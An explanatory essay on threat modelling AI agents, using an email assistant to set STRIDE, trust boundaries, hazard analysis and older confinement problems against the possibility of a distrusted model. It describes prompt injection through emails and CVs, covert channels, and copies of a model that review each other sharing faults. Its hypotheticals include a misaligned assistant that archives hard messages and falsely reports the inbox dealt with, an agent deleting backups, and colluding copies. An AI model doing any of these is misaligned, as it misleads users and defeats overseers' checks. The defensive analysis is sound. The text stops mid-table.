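# Treating the AI model as an untrusted principal in threat modelling

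## What are trust boundaries, principals and hazards?

Threat modelling means examining a system's design to work out how someone could attack it and what would stop them. When the system contains an AI model, the engineer has to decide how to classify it. Threat models usually list the AI model among the things to protect. The engineer can instead treat it as an untrusted principal, which is a party that can act inside the system, but no safety claim may depend on it behaving well. Several of these terms have narrower or odder meanings in computer security than in ordinary speech.

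### An assistant that reads and sends email

Suppose a company offers an assistant that reads its user's email and can send replies. Hawkins (2026), in *Claude Can Now Send And Reply To Your Gmail*, described one such product, built on Anthropic's AI model Claude. The core of the assistant is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on keeping such assistants within bounds, lists the parts around the model: a system prompt (standing instructions that fix the assistant's role), tools that reach outside services, and ordinary program code that carries the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. A model connected to tools in this way is an agent, because its outputs become actions.

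Security engineers often draw a system like this as a data flow diagram. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, an account of the method used at Microsoft, give the usual symbols: rectangles for people and services outside the system, circles for running programs, parallel lines for stored data and arrows for data in motion. The email assistant comes out like this:

- Rectangles: the user, and everyone who exchanges email with the user.
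- Circles: the assistant program, the model, a read tool and a send tool.
- Parallel lines: the mailbox, the contacts list and a log of what the assistant has done.
- Arrows: the user types a request, say "answer my accountant's question about the March invoices", and the assistant program hands it to the model. The model asks for the accountant's message, and the read tool fetches it. The model then writes a reply and asks to send it. The send tool delivers the reply, and the program adds a line to the log.

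The missing symbol is the dotted line for a trust boundary, a place where data or requests pass between parts that the engineer trusts to different degrees. Hernan and colleagues call the dotted line perhaps the most subjective of the symbols and say it means "you don't trust what's on the other side."

Anyone can write to the user, so a trust boundary should separate outside correspondents from everything else, and it has to extend into the mailbox because their messages end up there. *Agent-Sentry* treats contacts and drafts as trusted sources, because the email program manages them itself, and incoming messages and attachments as untrusted, because a third party may have written them. The boundary therefore divides the mailbox, and the read tool routinely carries text across it.

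That crossing makes prompt injection possible, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an outsider's instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, attributes the weakness to language models receiving trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream. The model can then follow an instruction in a stranger's email as though the user had typed it.

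### Assets, threats and STRIDE

An asset is something valuable that a threat model is meant to protect. Here the assets include the private contents of the mailbox, the credential that lets the assistant log in, and the user's reputation with the people who receive the mail. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* adds less traditional assets, including user trust and the integrity of an agent's actions, so the model's own conduct is also something to protect.

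A threat is someone or something acting in a way that could damage an asset, although Hernan and colleagues concede that even this term "is open to interpretation". Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* describes a vulnerability as a property of the system or its surroundings that, combined with a threat, can lead to a security failure. A security failure is a breach of the system's security policy, which is a short statement of how the system protects what matters, e.g. "mail goes only to people the user has chosen".

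Engineers use checklists so that they don't rely on whatever threats come to mind. STRIDE, the checklist Hernan and colleagues apply, is named for the initials of six types of threat, each of which endangers a property the system should have.

| Threat | Property at stake | Example on the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: claiming a false identity | Authentication | A stranger writes under the accountant's name and gets an answer meant for the accountant. |
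| Tampering: changing data without permission | Integrity | Someone edits the contacts list so that the accountant's entry leads to another address. |
| Repudiation: acting and then denying it | Non-repudiation | The user disowns an angry email, and the log cannot settle whether the user asked for it. |
| Information disclosure: leaking data | Confidentiality | A reply to one client quotes a private message from another. |
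| Denial of service: making the system unavailable | Availability | Someone floods the mailbox with long messages until the assistant uses up its daily allowance. |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining permissions one should not have | Authorization | A stranger, who has no right to send from the account, does so through a prompt injection. |

The threat in the repudiation row predates AI assistants. Microsoft illustrated it for ordinary software with the line "I didn't send that email". When an assistant can send mail, a user's denial is more plausible and sometimes true, because the assistant may have sent the email.

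Engineers choose which of the six questions to ask based on the symbol. In the scheme of Hernan and colleagues, a running program faces all six threats. Stored data and data in motion face tampering, disclosure and denial of service, while an outside party faces only spoofing and repudiation. So if an engineer redraws a circle (a running program) as a rectangle (an outside party), the questions change for that symbol and for every arrow that leaves it.

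### "Trusted" means "relied on"

Security engineers use "trust" to mean dependence, rather than good opinion as in ordinary speech. A component is trusted if its failure can break the security policy, and trustworthy if it won't fail. Anderson gives the example of an employee of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, who is caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat. Assuming nobody authorised the sale, the employee is "trusted but not trustworthy". The email assistant's send tool is trusted in this sense because delivering mail to the wrong address would break the policy, whatever the reputation of the firm that wrote the tool.

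The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as the "totality of protection mechanisms" that enforce a security policy, including hardware. Engineers try to keep this set small because each added component is one more that can fail. For AI agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes in this set the host operating system, the mechanisms that isolate programs from one another, the policy and a reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action according to the policy.

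Whether the model belongs to the trusted computing base depends on what else could block a bad action. If only a line in the system prompt forbids the assistant from writing to strangers, the policy fails whenever the model fails to follow that line. The model is then trusted, even if nobody intended it to be. If a separate check in front of the send tool compares each recipient with a list the user has approved, the claim "mail goes only to approved people" no longer depends on the model. The claim "replies are accurate" still does, because the check examines only addresses. A component is therefore trusted or untrusted relative to a particular claim.

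### Two meanings of "principal"

In computer security, a principal is a party to which a system attributes actions and grants permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder call it "the unit of accountability" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A principal need not be a person. Anderson's list includes roles, laptops, smartcards, communication channels, and compounds such as Bob acting for Alice in her absence.

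The email assistant is a compound of that kind, a model acting for a user. Whether the mail server can distinguish the two depends on how the assistant logs in. If it uses the user's own password, the server treats them as one principal and attributes everything to the user. If it has its own account, an administrator can allow it to read mail but not delete it, withdraw that permission later, and tell from the server's records whether the user or the assistant sent a given message.

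Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use "principal" to mean nearly the opposite, a party that the model serves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The three types are Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers who build products on Claude) and users.

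The two senses overlap only in part on the email diagram. The user is a principal in both. Anthropic is one of Claude's principals in the alignment sense, yet it need not hold any permission on the mailbox. The model is a principal in the security sense as soon as it has an account of its own. (It can also become one in the alignment sense, though only towards other models: when one copy of Claude directs others, the constitution gives it the role of operator or user for them.)

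The accountant is not one of Claude's principals. Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions in a shared email as information and take its directions from its principals. This guidance may well make prompt injection rarer, but it cannot support a security claim by an engineer who has decided not to trust the model. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the document.

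### Threats and hazards

Safety engineers in fields such as aviation and chemical processing start instead with losses, meaning harm to anything that the people concerned value, and work back to hazards. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For example, two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard, even though they may not collide.

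For the email assistant, one hazard is that private mail has gone to someone the user did not choose. The recipient might delete it unread, but in the worst case they publish it, and the user suffers a loss of sensitive information. The hazard should be defined by where the mail goes, because the assistant's designer can control that but not what recipients do. In the handbook's example, the designer of a nuclear plant similarly cannot control the wind.

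The definition of a hazard leaves out its cause. An email could go to the wrong person because of a stranger's prompt injection, a fault in the send tool, or a user having two contacts called Sam. Leveson and Thomas want hazards stated "regardless of the cause" and warn analysts against including causes such as "brake failure" in the list. A threat, by contrast, requires someone or something that acts. The same misdirected email can therefore appear in a threat model as information disclosure by an attacker and in a hazard analysis as a dangerous state with several possible causes.

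The difference affects how engineers reason about likelihood. Hernan and colleagues point out that an engineer might ignore a flaw with a one in a billion chance of appearing at random. But an attacker who knows about the flaw will set up the conditions that trigger it, so those odds no longer show how likely it is to occur.

### Where misalignment fits

A misaligned model is one whose goals or behaviour depart from what its developers or deployers intended. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind define misalignment more narrowly, as the AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. They distinguish it from misuse, where the user is the adversary, and from mistakes, where the system does not know that its output will cause harm. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include cases where a model acts, as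 if by instinct, on biases it picked up in training.

If the email assistant picks the wrong Sam, it has made a mistake. But a model could also learn in training that users like to hear their inbox is clear. It might then archive the difficult messages unanswered and report that it has dealt with everything. Nobody would have attacked the system, and every step would have used a permission the user had granted.

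A model's own misconduct fits awkwardly into a list of threats. An engineer using STRIDE goes through the system diagram and asks what an attacker could do to each part. The model is one of those parts, so the engineer must recast it as a party that acts before listing its conduct as a threat. Misalignment doesn't belong in a list of hazards either. "Important messages go unanswered without the user's knowledge" is a hazard, but "the model is misaligned" is not, because it describes one component and names a cause. Misalignment comes in later, when the analyst asks how the hazard might arise, alongside causes such as software bugs and tired operators. It may differ from those causes because a misaligned model could look for gaps in the safeguards. Shah and colleagues identify the key driver of misalignment risk as the AI being an adversary.

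### Three ways to draw the same box

An engineer can treat the model as an asset to protect, a component to rely on or a party to distrust. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) do all three within a few pages. They list the integrity of the agent's behaviour among the assets, which is where asset-centred methods begin. They place the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine what the model does) in the trusted computing base. They also call the model an "untrusted code generator" whose outputs the system must validate before running them.

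Some of these ways of treating the model are compatible. A company can guard the weights against theft and still check every email the model asks to send. It is harder to both rely on the model and distrust it, because any given safety claim either depends on the model behaving well or holds even if it misbehaves. Unless the threat model specifies which, it is unclear what the system's safety depends on.

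Threat modellers have long drawn some insiders as outsiders. Hernan and colleagues work through a system that collects accounting files from a company's own sales staff. Their early diagram shows the software on the salespeople's laptops in some detail. The improved version replaces all of it with plain rectangles outside the boundary, because an attacker there can do anything. They no longer assume that data from a laptop came from the approved program, used in the approved way, though they don't accuse the sales staff of dishonesty.

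Recent papers on agents apply the same treatment to the model, though they differ in their reasons and in how far they take it. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) assumes an "honest but vulnerable" agent, which never sets out to break the rules but can be misled by outsiders. *Trident* (2026), a design for securing agents that use several models, trusts none of them and bases its guarantees on a reference monitor, a human approval step and a policy written in advance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumption about the model's inherent behaviour, including whether it is misaligned. It aims to block prohibited actions whatever their cause, which brings its security argument close to the way safety engineers think about hazards.

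Treating the model as untrusted means relying on the policy instead. According to the same paper, enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what people wanted, and checking this is an open research problem. For example, if the user's rule is "mail goes only to approved people", a reply to an approved accountant with the wrong client's invoices attached still complies.

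## What does a threat model find when the AI model is the thing to protect?

An engineer who classes the model as an asset asks what an attacker could do to it. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) adapted the six STRIDE threats to machine learning but worked through only data assets, such as training sets. Their 2022 paper, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, extended the method to models and design documents.

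### From asset to threat

The analyst begins by listing the assets that each stage of the system's life cycle uses or produces, from collecting data through training and tuning to deployment and maintenance. "The model" is several assets. The learning algorithm, the settings that engineers fix before training, the weights, the trained model and the deployed model that users can query each get their own entry, because each can fail in its own way.

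Mauri and Damiani then ask how each asset can fail, using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a method that began in the military and spread to aerospace and manufacturing. The analyst asks what the asset is for, what it must not do and what could go wrong with it. A trained model is meant to perform a task, such as predicting equipment faults, and it fails when live data differ so much from the training data that its performance drops.

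The analyst then names the security property that a failure would violate. Mauri and Damiani redefine the six STRIDE properties for machine learning and assign two of them, integrity and availability, to the trained model. Integrity means that unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information a model uses or generates. Availability means that the model computes useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise.

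After that, finding the threats is nearly mechanical. As in ordinary STRIDE, each property maps to the threat that violates it, so integrity maps to tampering and availability to denial of service. The analyst works out with the system's developers how each threat could occur. In one known attack on trained models, the attacker replaces the legitimate model file with a poisoned one. Mauri and Damiani think this is more likely when the model runs in the cloud.

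Choosing safeguards is the last and least developed step. The 2021 paper puts it out of scope. The 2022 paper says that no framework of safeguards designed for machine-learning models exists, and suggests that distributed ledgers (shared records that are hard to alter unnoticed) could provide one.

Live data can drift away from the training data without any attacker. Mauri and Damiani define tampering as an attacker modifying information, and denial of service as exhausting the resources a service needs. Ordinary drift fits neither definition, so it is not counted as a threat, even though they recognise that failures can come from a system's design as well as from an adversary.

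### A fault predictor for solar farms

The case study in the 2022 paper is a system that predicts hardware failures for Lightsource, a European renewable energy company. Sensors at the power stations send readings to data logger cards, which sign them cryptographically. The readings go to the company's platform, which removes identifying details, and then to a separate analytics platform that hosts the model. The predictions appear on a dashboard, which employees use to plan maintenance.

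An attacker could tamper with the training data by injecting false readings or by switching the labels on real ones. The loggers' signatures rule out injected readings but not switched labels, because the company's platform adds the labels after the loggers have signed the readings. An analyst who knew only that "the training data is signed" would probably have missed the label switching.

In the paper's example of a threat to the trained model, an attacker with remote access to the analytics platform moves the model from a graphics processor to a slower general-purpose processor. This doubles the delay, and the predictions arrive out of date. Mauri and Damiani classify the attack as tampering, although its effect on the employees using the dashboard looks more like denial of service.

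Mauri and Damiani then score the threats with DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 1 to 10 and averages the ratings. Tampering with the model gets 6, 4, 5, 5 and 6, an average of 5.2. Tampering with the training data averages 4.4 and spoofing 4.0, and all three count as medium risks. This makes the model the most exposed of the assets they scored, but only by 0.8. They warn that DREAD ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, so the ranking shouldn't carry much weight.

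### Drawing the system or looking up the attack

STRIDE-AI derives threats from the analyst's own system. The alternative is to start from attacks that others have already described. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guide for security reviews, combines the two approaches. It provides questions to ask about a product and lists eleven threats, most with a severity rating and safeguards. It also compares each threat with a more familiar one. For example, subtly altering an input to get a chosen classification resembles gaining elevated privileges remotely, because the attacker "is now in control of your model". The guide's first piece of advice is to assume that someone has compromised both the training data and its supplier.

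Adam Shostack, who wrote the account of STRIDE with Hernan and Lambert, welcomed the guide with reservations in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). The guide's advice that engineers change how they view trust boundaries puzzled him. He thought it amounted to keeping track of all the boundaries, including those around training data, which an engineer can do by putting the training data on the data flow diagram. He also worried that so many review questions implied a security adviser arriving at the end of a project, and he suggested asking them earlier and in the future tense ("Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?"). He was surprised to find so little on bias.

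Shostack's best example is an attack described in a companion Microsoft document. The attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that the model classifies a normal scan as abnormal, supposedly without any special privileges. When Shostack sketched the system, he saw that an attacker who obtained and altered the image would still need permission to write it back to the hospital's image store. However, he wouldn't expect analysts using STRIDE to discover this type of attack without special training, because they would need to have read about it first.

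Public catalogues list known attacks on AI models. ATLAS, a knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE, groups attack techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, such as stealing credentials. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 release contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. It also graded the evidence for each technique, from "feasible" (shown to work in research) through "demonstrated" to "realized". *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. An engineer using either catalogue goes through the entries and asks which apply.

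Mauri and Damiani object that catalogues of this kind are static. That seems less fair to ATLAS today. The July 2026 version of *ATLAS* (2026) includes entries that MITRE created on 31 July, one of them about attackers publishing poisoned tools for AI agents. But a catalogue can't show that one company's platform adds labels after the signature. It also reflects its compilers' view of what counts as an attack.

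### What these methods find well

Used together, diagrams and catalogues cover four types of attack thoroughly:

- Poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data to change what the model learns. Marshall and colleagues imagine a company that trains on oil futures data from a well-known website, which an attacker then breaks into. In 2019 they considered poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because standard defences were lacking and developers relied on public data that nobody had vetted.
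- Theft of the model. An attacker can copy the file of weights, or query the model often enough to build a near-equivalent. Safeguards include encrypting the file, limiting the number of queries and rounding the confidence scores that the model returns.
- Evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input that the model gets wrong. For example, someone shines coloured light on a stop sign and a self-driving car fails to recognise it.
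- Leaks of training data. Researchers have worked out which main procedure a hospital patient had from attributes such as age and gender.

Mauri and Damiani define the last of these exactly. Let *F* be a model trained on a data set *f*, and let *F′* be a model trained on the same data with one record, *e*, swapped for a random one. The data set is confidential if, for any *e*, an observer of *F* can infer nothing about *e* that they couldn't have inferred by observing *F′*. Including your record in the training data should therefore tell an observer nothing extra about you.

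In all four cases, a trust boundary separates an attacker from an asset, which is the arrangement data flow diagrams were designed to show.

### Does any step ask what the model might do by itself?

Two of the questions in STRIDE-AI come close to treating the model itself as a possible source of harm. The analyst asks what the asset must not do, and how it could "perform an unintended function". The misaligned email assistant archives difficult messages unanswered and reports that it has dealt with everything, which an analyst could record as an unintended function. Mauri and Damiani instead answer that a deployed model might perform poorly, or that someone might doctor it to benefit malicious third parties.

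Suppose the analyst does write it down. The next step is to name the property that the assistant has violated.

| Property | STRIDE-AI definition, shortened | Has the assistant violated it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The model verifiably generated the output. | No. The false report is the model's own. |
| Integrity | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information. | No. No third party was involved. |
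| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model generated the output. | No. The log shows that it did. |
| Confidentiality | Using the model exposes only its input and output. | No. Nothing leaked. |
| Availability | The model computes useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from noise. | Arguably. A false report is not useful. |
| Authorization | Only authorised parties can present inputs and receive outputs. | No. The user made the request and got the reply. |

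None of the six properties limits what the model may do with a tool. Availability is the only one that comes close, because Mauri and Damiani add that outputs should reflect the model's intended purpose. But the threat paired with availability is denial of service, so the analyst would look for someone exhausting the system's resources. Authorization covers only who may query the model.

In the appendix to the solar case study, Mauri and Damiani also list the model's stream of predictions as an asset and assign it four threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation and denial of service. An analyst working from this list would ask whether someone could forge, alter, disown or block a prediction, but not whether a genuine prediction could mislead the employees.

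I think this was a reasonable omission for the system they were studying.

The solar model returns numbers to a dashboard, and employees decide what to do about them. The model has no permissions of its own to misuse, but the email assistant can archive and send emails.

Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to identify actions a model could take that would harm customers, but most of the questions under that heading are about outsiders, e.g. whether an attacker could damage the company's reputation by forcing the product to do something. Shostack counted three out of eight that concerned trolling or bad publicity. The guide's questions on poisoned data include a more useful one for the email assistant: how would you know if the outputs were wrong but nothing reported an error? That could happen without an attacker. The companion document describes eleven attacks and six unintentional failures,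 but the guide's list of threats includes only the attacks.

### How far newer guidance has moved

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a 2026 post on threat modelling, still tells teams to start with assets. But it covers accidents as well as attacks, and it has teams ask which actions the system should never take. That question applies whatever causes the action, so an analyst could use it unchanged for a misaligned model.

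The accidents are mainly mistakes by users, who overestimate the system, use its outputs in the wrong context or accept errors they should have caught. Microsoft's recommended safeguards deal more directly with the model's own conduct. Microsoft assumes that the model "may misunderstand intent", so it recommends giving the system as few permissions as possible, listing the external services it may call and requiring human approval for irreversible actions. These measures would also restrict a misaligned model.

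The reasoning about likelihood transfers less well to an untrusted model. Microsoft points out that a one-in-a-million behaviour could occur thousands of times a day in a global product, so teams should set priorities by severity and use likelihood only to decide how to respond. This is good advice for random failures, but a model looking for gaps in the safeguards would make those odds unreliable, just as a human attacker does.

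For generative AI, NIST's taxonomy adds "misuse" to evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Cisco, which employs two of the taxonomy's authors, explains misuse as attackers getting a model to produce harmful output, rather than as misconduct by the model.

In the July 2026 version of ATLAS, MITRE defines all 16 tactics by what "the adversary" is trying to do. Agents appear as targets, because an adversary who takes control of an agent on someone's computer gains the agent's level of access. MITRE (2026) has also begun developing attack simulations for defenders to practise on, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. An engineer could read "the adversary" as the model itself. Some tactics would still apply, since an agent could steal credentials or seek higher permissions, but others, such as gaining access to an AI model, make little sense when the adversary is the model.

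In response, a small independent project called AEGIS has built its own catalogue, *ATX-1*, which starts from the gap between what an agent can do with its tools and what it is authorised to do. AEGIS argues that ATLAS cannot represent an agent overstepping its authority, because in that case nobody has attacked the AI system. The wording of ATLAS's tactics supports this argument, although an individual technique might still cover such a case.

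OWASP, a non-profit known for its top-ten lists of software risks, has gone furthest in treating the model as a possible source of harm. Its earlier list for language models included "excessive agency", meaning that a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should and takes actions with unintended consequences. The security company Trend Micro noted that this entry left open whether the harm was intentional. In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They describe its tenth entry, "Rogue Agents", as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

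Security companies disagree about what the entry covers. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* refers to "compromised or malicious agents" and likens them to insider threats, while Aikido refers to "compromised or misaligned agents". Accounts of the ninth entry, on people trusting agents too much, also differ. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe polished explanations that led human operators to approve harmful actions, and mention no attacker. Palo Alto Networks, in its summary, describes attackers exploiting that trust.

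The word "compromised" implies an outside attacker, but not all of Aikido's examples of rogue agents involve one. In one example, an agent keeps leaking data after a single prompt injection. The engineer can trace the leak to an attacker's text and try to keep such text away from the agent. In another, an agent deletes the backups to cut costs. No attacker is involved, so the engineer has to ask why a cost-cutting agent had permission to delete backups.

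## On what grounds might a model be distrusted?

Filtering the incoming text might have stopped the agent that leaked data but not the one that deleted the backups, so the right safeguard depends partly on why the model might misbehave.

There are four broad reasons to distrust a model: it may make mistakes, be steered by an outsider's text, pursue its own goals, or act together with other instances of itself. Security researchers worked on a problem similar to each of these long before language models existed, and much of today's advice adapts their solutions.

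### Mistakes

When the email assistant writes to the wrong Sam, it is only an unreliable program. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs a service program that someone else owns. Even if the program can access only the data he gives it, it can harm him by not performing as advertised or by leaking that data to its owner. Lampson saw no general technical solution to poor performance "short of program certification", but noted that wrong outputs at least give the customer evidence for a claim.

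Certifying a language model would be hard. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, an article by the security consultancy NCC Group, points out that engineers cannot easily measure in advance how a model will respond to arbitrary kinds of input. They can instead limit the damage by applying the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its task requires. *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems* (Jordan, 1987), written for the US National Computer Security Center, says this limits harm from accidents and errors as well as from unauthorised use.

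Engineers can also add a fallback. NCC Group describes an oil processing plant where models monitor the sensors for signs of danger. If the models miss something, other mechanisms should be able to shut down the process. For the email assistant, a fallback could be a warning whenever two contacts share a first name.

Safeguards like these work well against mistakes because nobody chooses them, so the assistant has no tendency to go wrong exactly where the warning is missing. The engineer can measure its error rate in testing and expect roughly the same rate in use, provided the emails are similar.

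### Steering by an outsider

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and kept them in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there.

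The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy had trouble finding the faulty line of code. The part that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler could have refused to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files too. A ban on the whole directory would have blocked users with legitimate access to it.

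He concluded that the compiler was acting on authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and "had no way to keep them apart". Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to state whose authority it was using. This would have stopped the overwriting, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protecting.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the permission token, an unforgeable value that both identifies a file and allows its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold a token for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no token for that file to give the compiler, and couldn't make the compiler write to it just by supplying its name.

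The email assistant is in a similar position. It has the user's authority to send mail, and it reads text from strangers who lack that authority. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. His example is a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow it.

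SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which stop the database from treating the typed text as a command. David C argues that a language model can't separate commands from data in this way, because it only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

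Hardy's remedy therefore only partly works for a model. The compiler's programmers decide in advance which token to use for each output. A model that holds one token for writing to the accountant and another for writing to a journalist chooses between them while running, and a stranger's email can influence that choice. The tokens still prevent the model from writing to anyone else.

David C recommends using ordinary program code to restrict what the system can do. He also repeats a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes a party's information, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that had just read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was allowed to do. He suggests that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

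### Ends of its own

Hardy mentions a "companion problem", the Trojan horse, which is a program that does something useful but also contains a hidden function that misuses the permissions of whoever runs it. In this case the user is honest and the fault is in the program, whereas in the earlier case a user misdirected the compiler, which had no hidden function.

Jordan's example has an honest user, Doe, and a dishonest one, Drake. Doe has set the access list on a sensitive file so that only he can read it. Drake writes a useful utility program with a hidden function and recommends it to Doe. When Doe runs the program, it works perfectly but also copies his file into one of Drake's. Drake has set the access list on his own file so that programs Doe runs can write to it and Drake can read it.

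The access lists permitted every step. Such lists are a form of discretionary access control, in which users decide who may see their files. On most systems, a program inherits all the rights of the user who runs it. The computer checked whether Doe was allowed to read the file and write to Drake's, but it had no way to check whether Doe wanted to do either.

Mandatory access rules were the remedy. An administrator assigns a sensitivity level to each file and a clearance to each user, and a program runs at the level of the user who started it. Under the \*-property, or confinement property, of the Bell–LaPadula security model, a program running at level *p* may write to a file at level *f* only if *f* ≥ *p*. Suppose Doe works at the sensitive level and Drake at the non-sensitive level. Drake's program can still read Doe's file because it is running as Doe, but the reference monitor blocks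 it from writing to Drake's non-sensitive file.

The rule has to hold even when a program runs with its user's full authority, because a Trojan horse has that authority. A program acting as Doe could lift any restriction that Doe could lift. The \*-property compares two levels, and Doe cannot change the result. This also prevents Doe from copying a harmless paragraph into a non-sensitive file.

Suppose the user of the email assistant keeps a list of approved recipients, and the assistant logs in as the user. If the user can add names to the list from the account, so can the assistant. The assistant can't use the account to change a rule that the employer sets for both of them, e.g. that messages drawing on client files never leave the company.

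Lampson's note dealt with what he called the confinement problem, the more general problem of how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak its customer's data to anyone. A program with a memory can keep the data until its owner next uses the program. It can also write the data to a file or send it in a message. It can even encode some of the data in the bill for its services, because the owner gets a copy.

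Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which the program keeps no memory between uses and calls no other program. He thought this impractical, because programs need services from the operating system. He therefore let the confined program call programs that the customer trusts, and required any other program it calls to be confined too. He also wanted the customer to determine what goes into every remaining channel, including the bill. Lampson pointed out that industrial purchase orders work this way, since the customer states the price and the supplier may decline the order.

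A misaligned model differs from these programs in where its purpose comes from. Drake put the hidden function into his utility, and Lampson's service leaks to its owner, but a model could acquire an unwanted goal in training without anyone intending it. The \*-property would block the copying whether a person or the model had thought of it.

A bigger difference is that both remedies were designed to stop leaks. The misaligned assistant that archives difficult messages without answering them leaks nothing. In Lampson's terms, it fails to perform as advertised, a problem he had no general solution for. His consolation about evidence doesn't apply either, because the assistant reports that it has dealt with everything and the user has no reason to check.

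### Several instances together

A company might run many copies of the same model, some reading client files and others posting to its website. Each copy could stay within its own permissions while the group does something no single copy could, such as publishing the contents of a client file.

To do that, the copies would need a way to pass information. An engineer can block messages and shared files, but Lampson also identified covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. For example, one program can vary how heavily it loads the computer while another observes the changes in speed, though such a channel may be very slow. Lampson proposed that the operating system control the signal by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity. Because this could require substantial resources, he also suggested a less demanding option for customers who could accept some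 leakage, which was to limit how much information the channel can carry.

Ordinary channels matter at least as much for today's agents. NCC Group warns that if one model reads untrusted text and a second model reads the first model's output, the second deserves no more trust than the first. Lampson similarly requires that any untrusted program called by a confined program also be confined.

The other older problem concerns components that are supposed to check one another. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree by messenger on whether to attack. Some may be traitors, who can do anything, including telling different generals different things. A component that fails in this unrestricted way has a Byzantine fault.

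Three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose a commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports an order to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent different orders. Loyal lieutenants must obey a loyal commander, and the commander might be loyal, so the first has to attack. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who did receive an order to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

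A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority, or retreats if there is none. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports against one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they do the same thing. In general, withstanding *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues show that if the generals can sign their messages unforgeably, the problem can be solved for any number of traitors.

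This result led to systems that run several copies of a service and tolerate arbitrary behaviour by fewer than a third of them. Because most of the copies must stay sound, designers can have different people write each version so that one bug doesn't affect them all. However, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post on an early system of this kind, notes that developers tend to make similar mistakes.

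Copies of one model have the same weights, so they share whatever faults they learned in training. Suppose one copy of the email assistant reports on the inbox and another reviews the report. If the first learned that users like to hear their inbox is clear, so did the second, which might then approve a false report without the two ever communicating. Two reviewers who each miss one false report in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but still one in 100 if they missed the same reports. Using models from different developers should help, though their faults may not be independent either.

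### Which safeguards stop working

The last column of the table lists what an engineer can no longer rely on once each possibility is taken seriously.

| Reason for distrust | Older problem | Who chooses the harmful action? | Does it last beyond a session? | Might the model hide it? | What no longer suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
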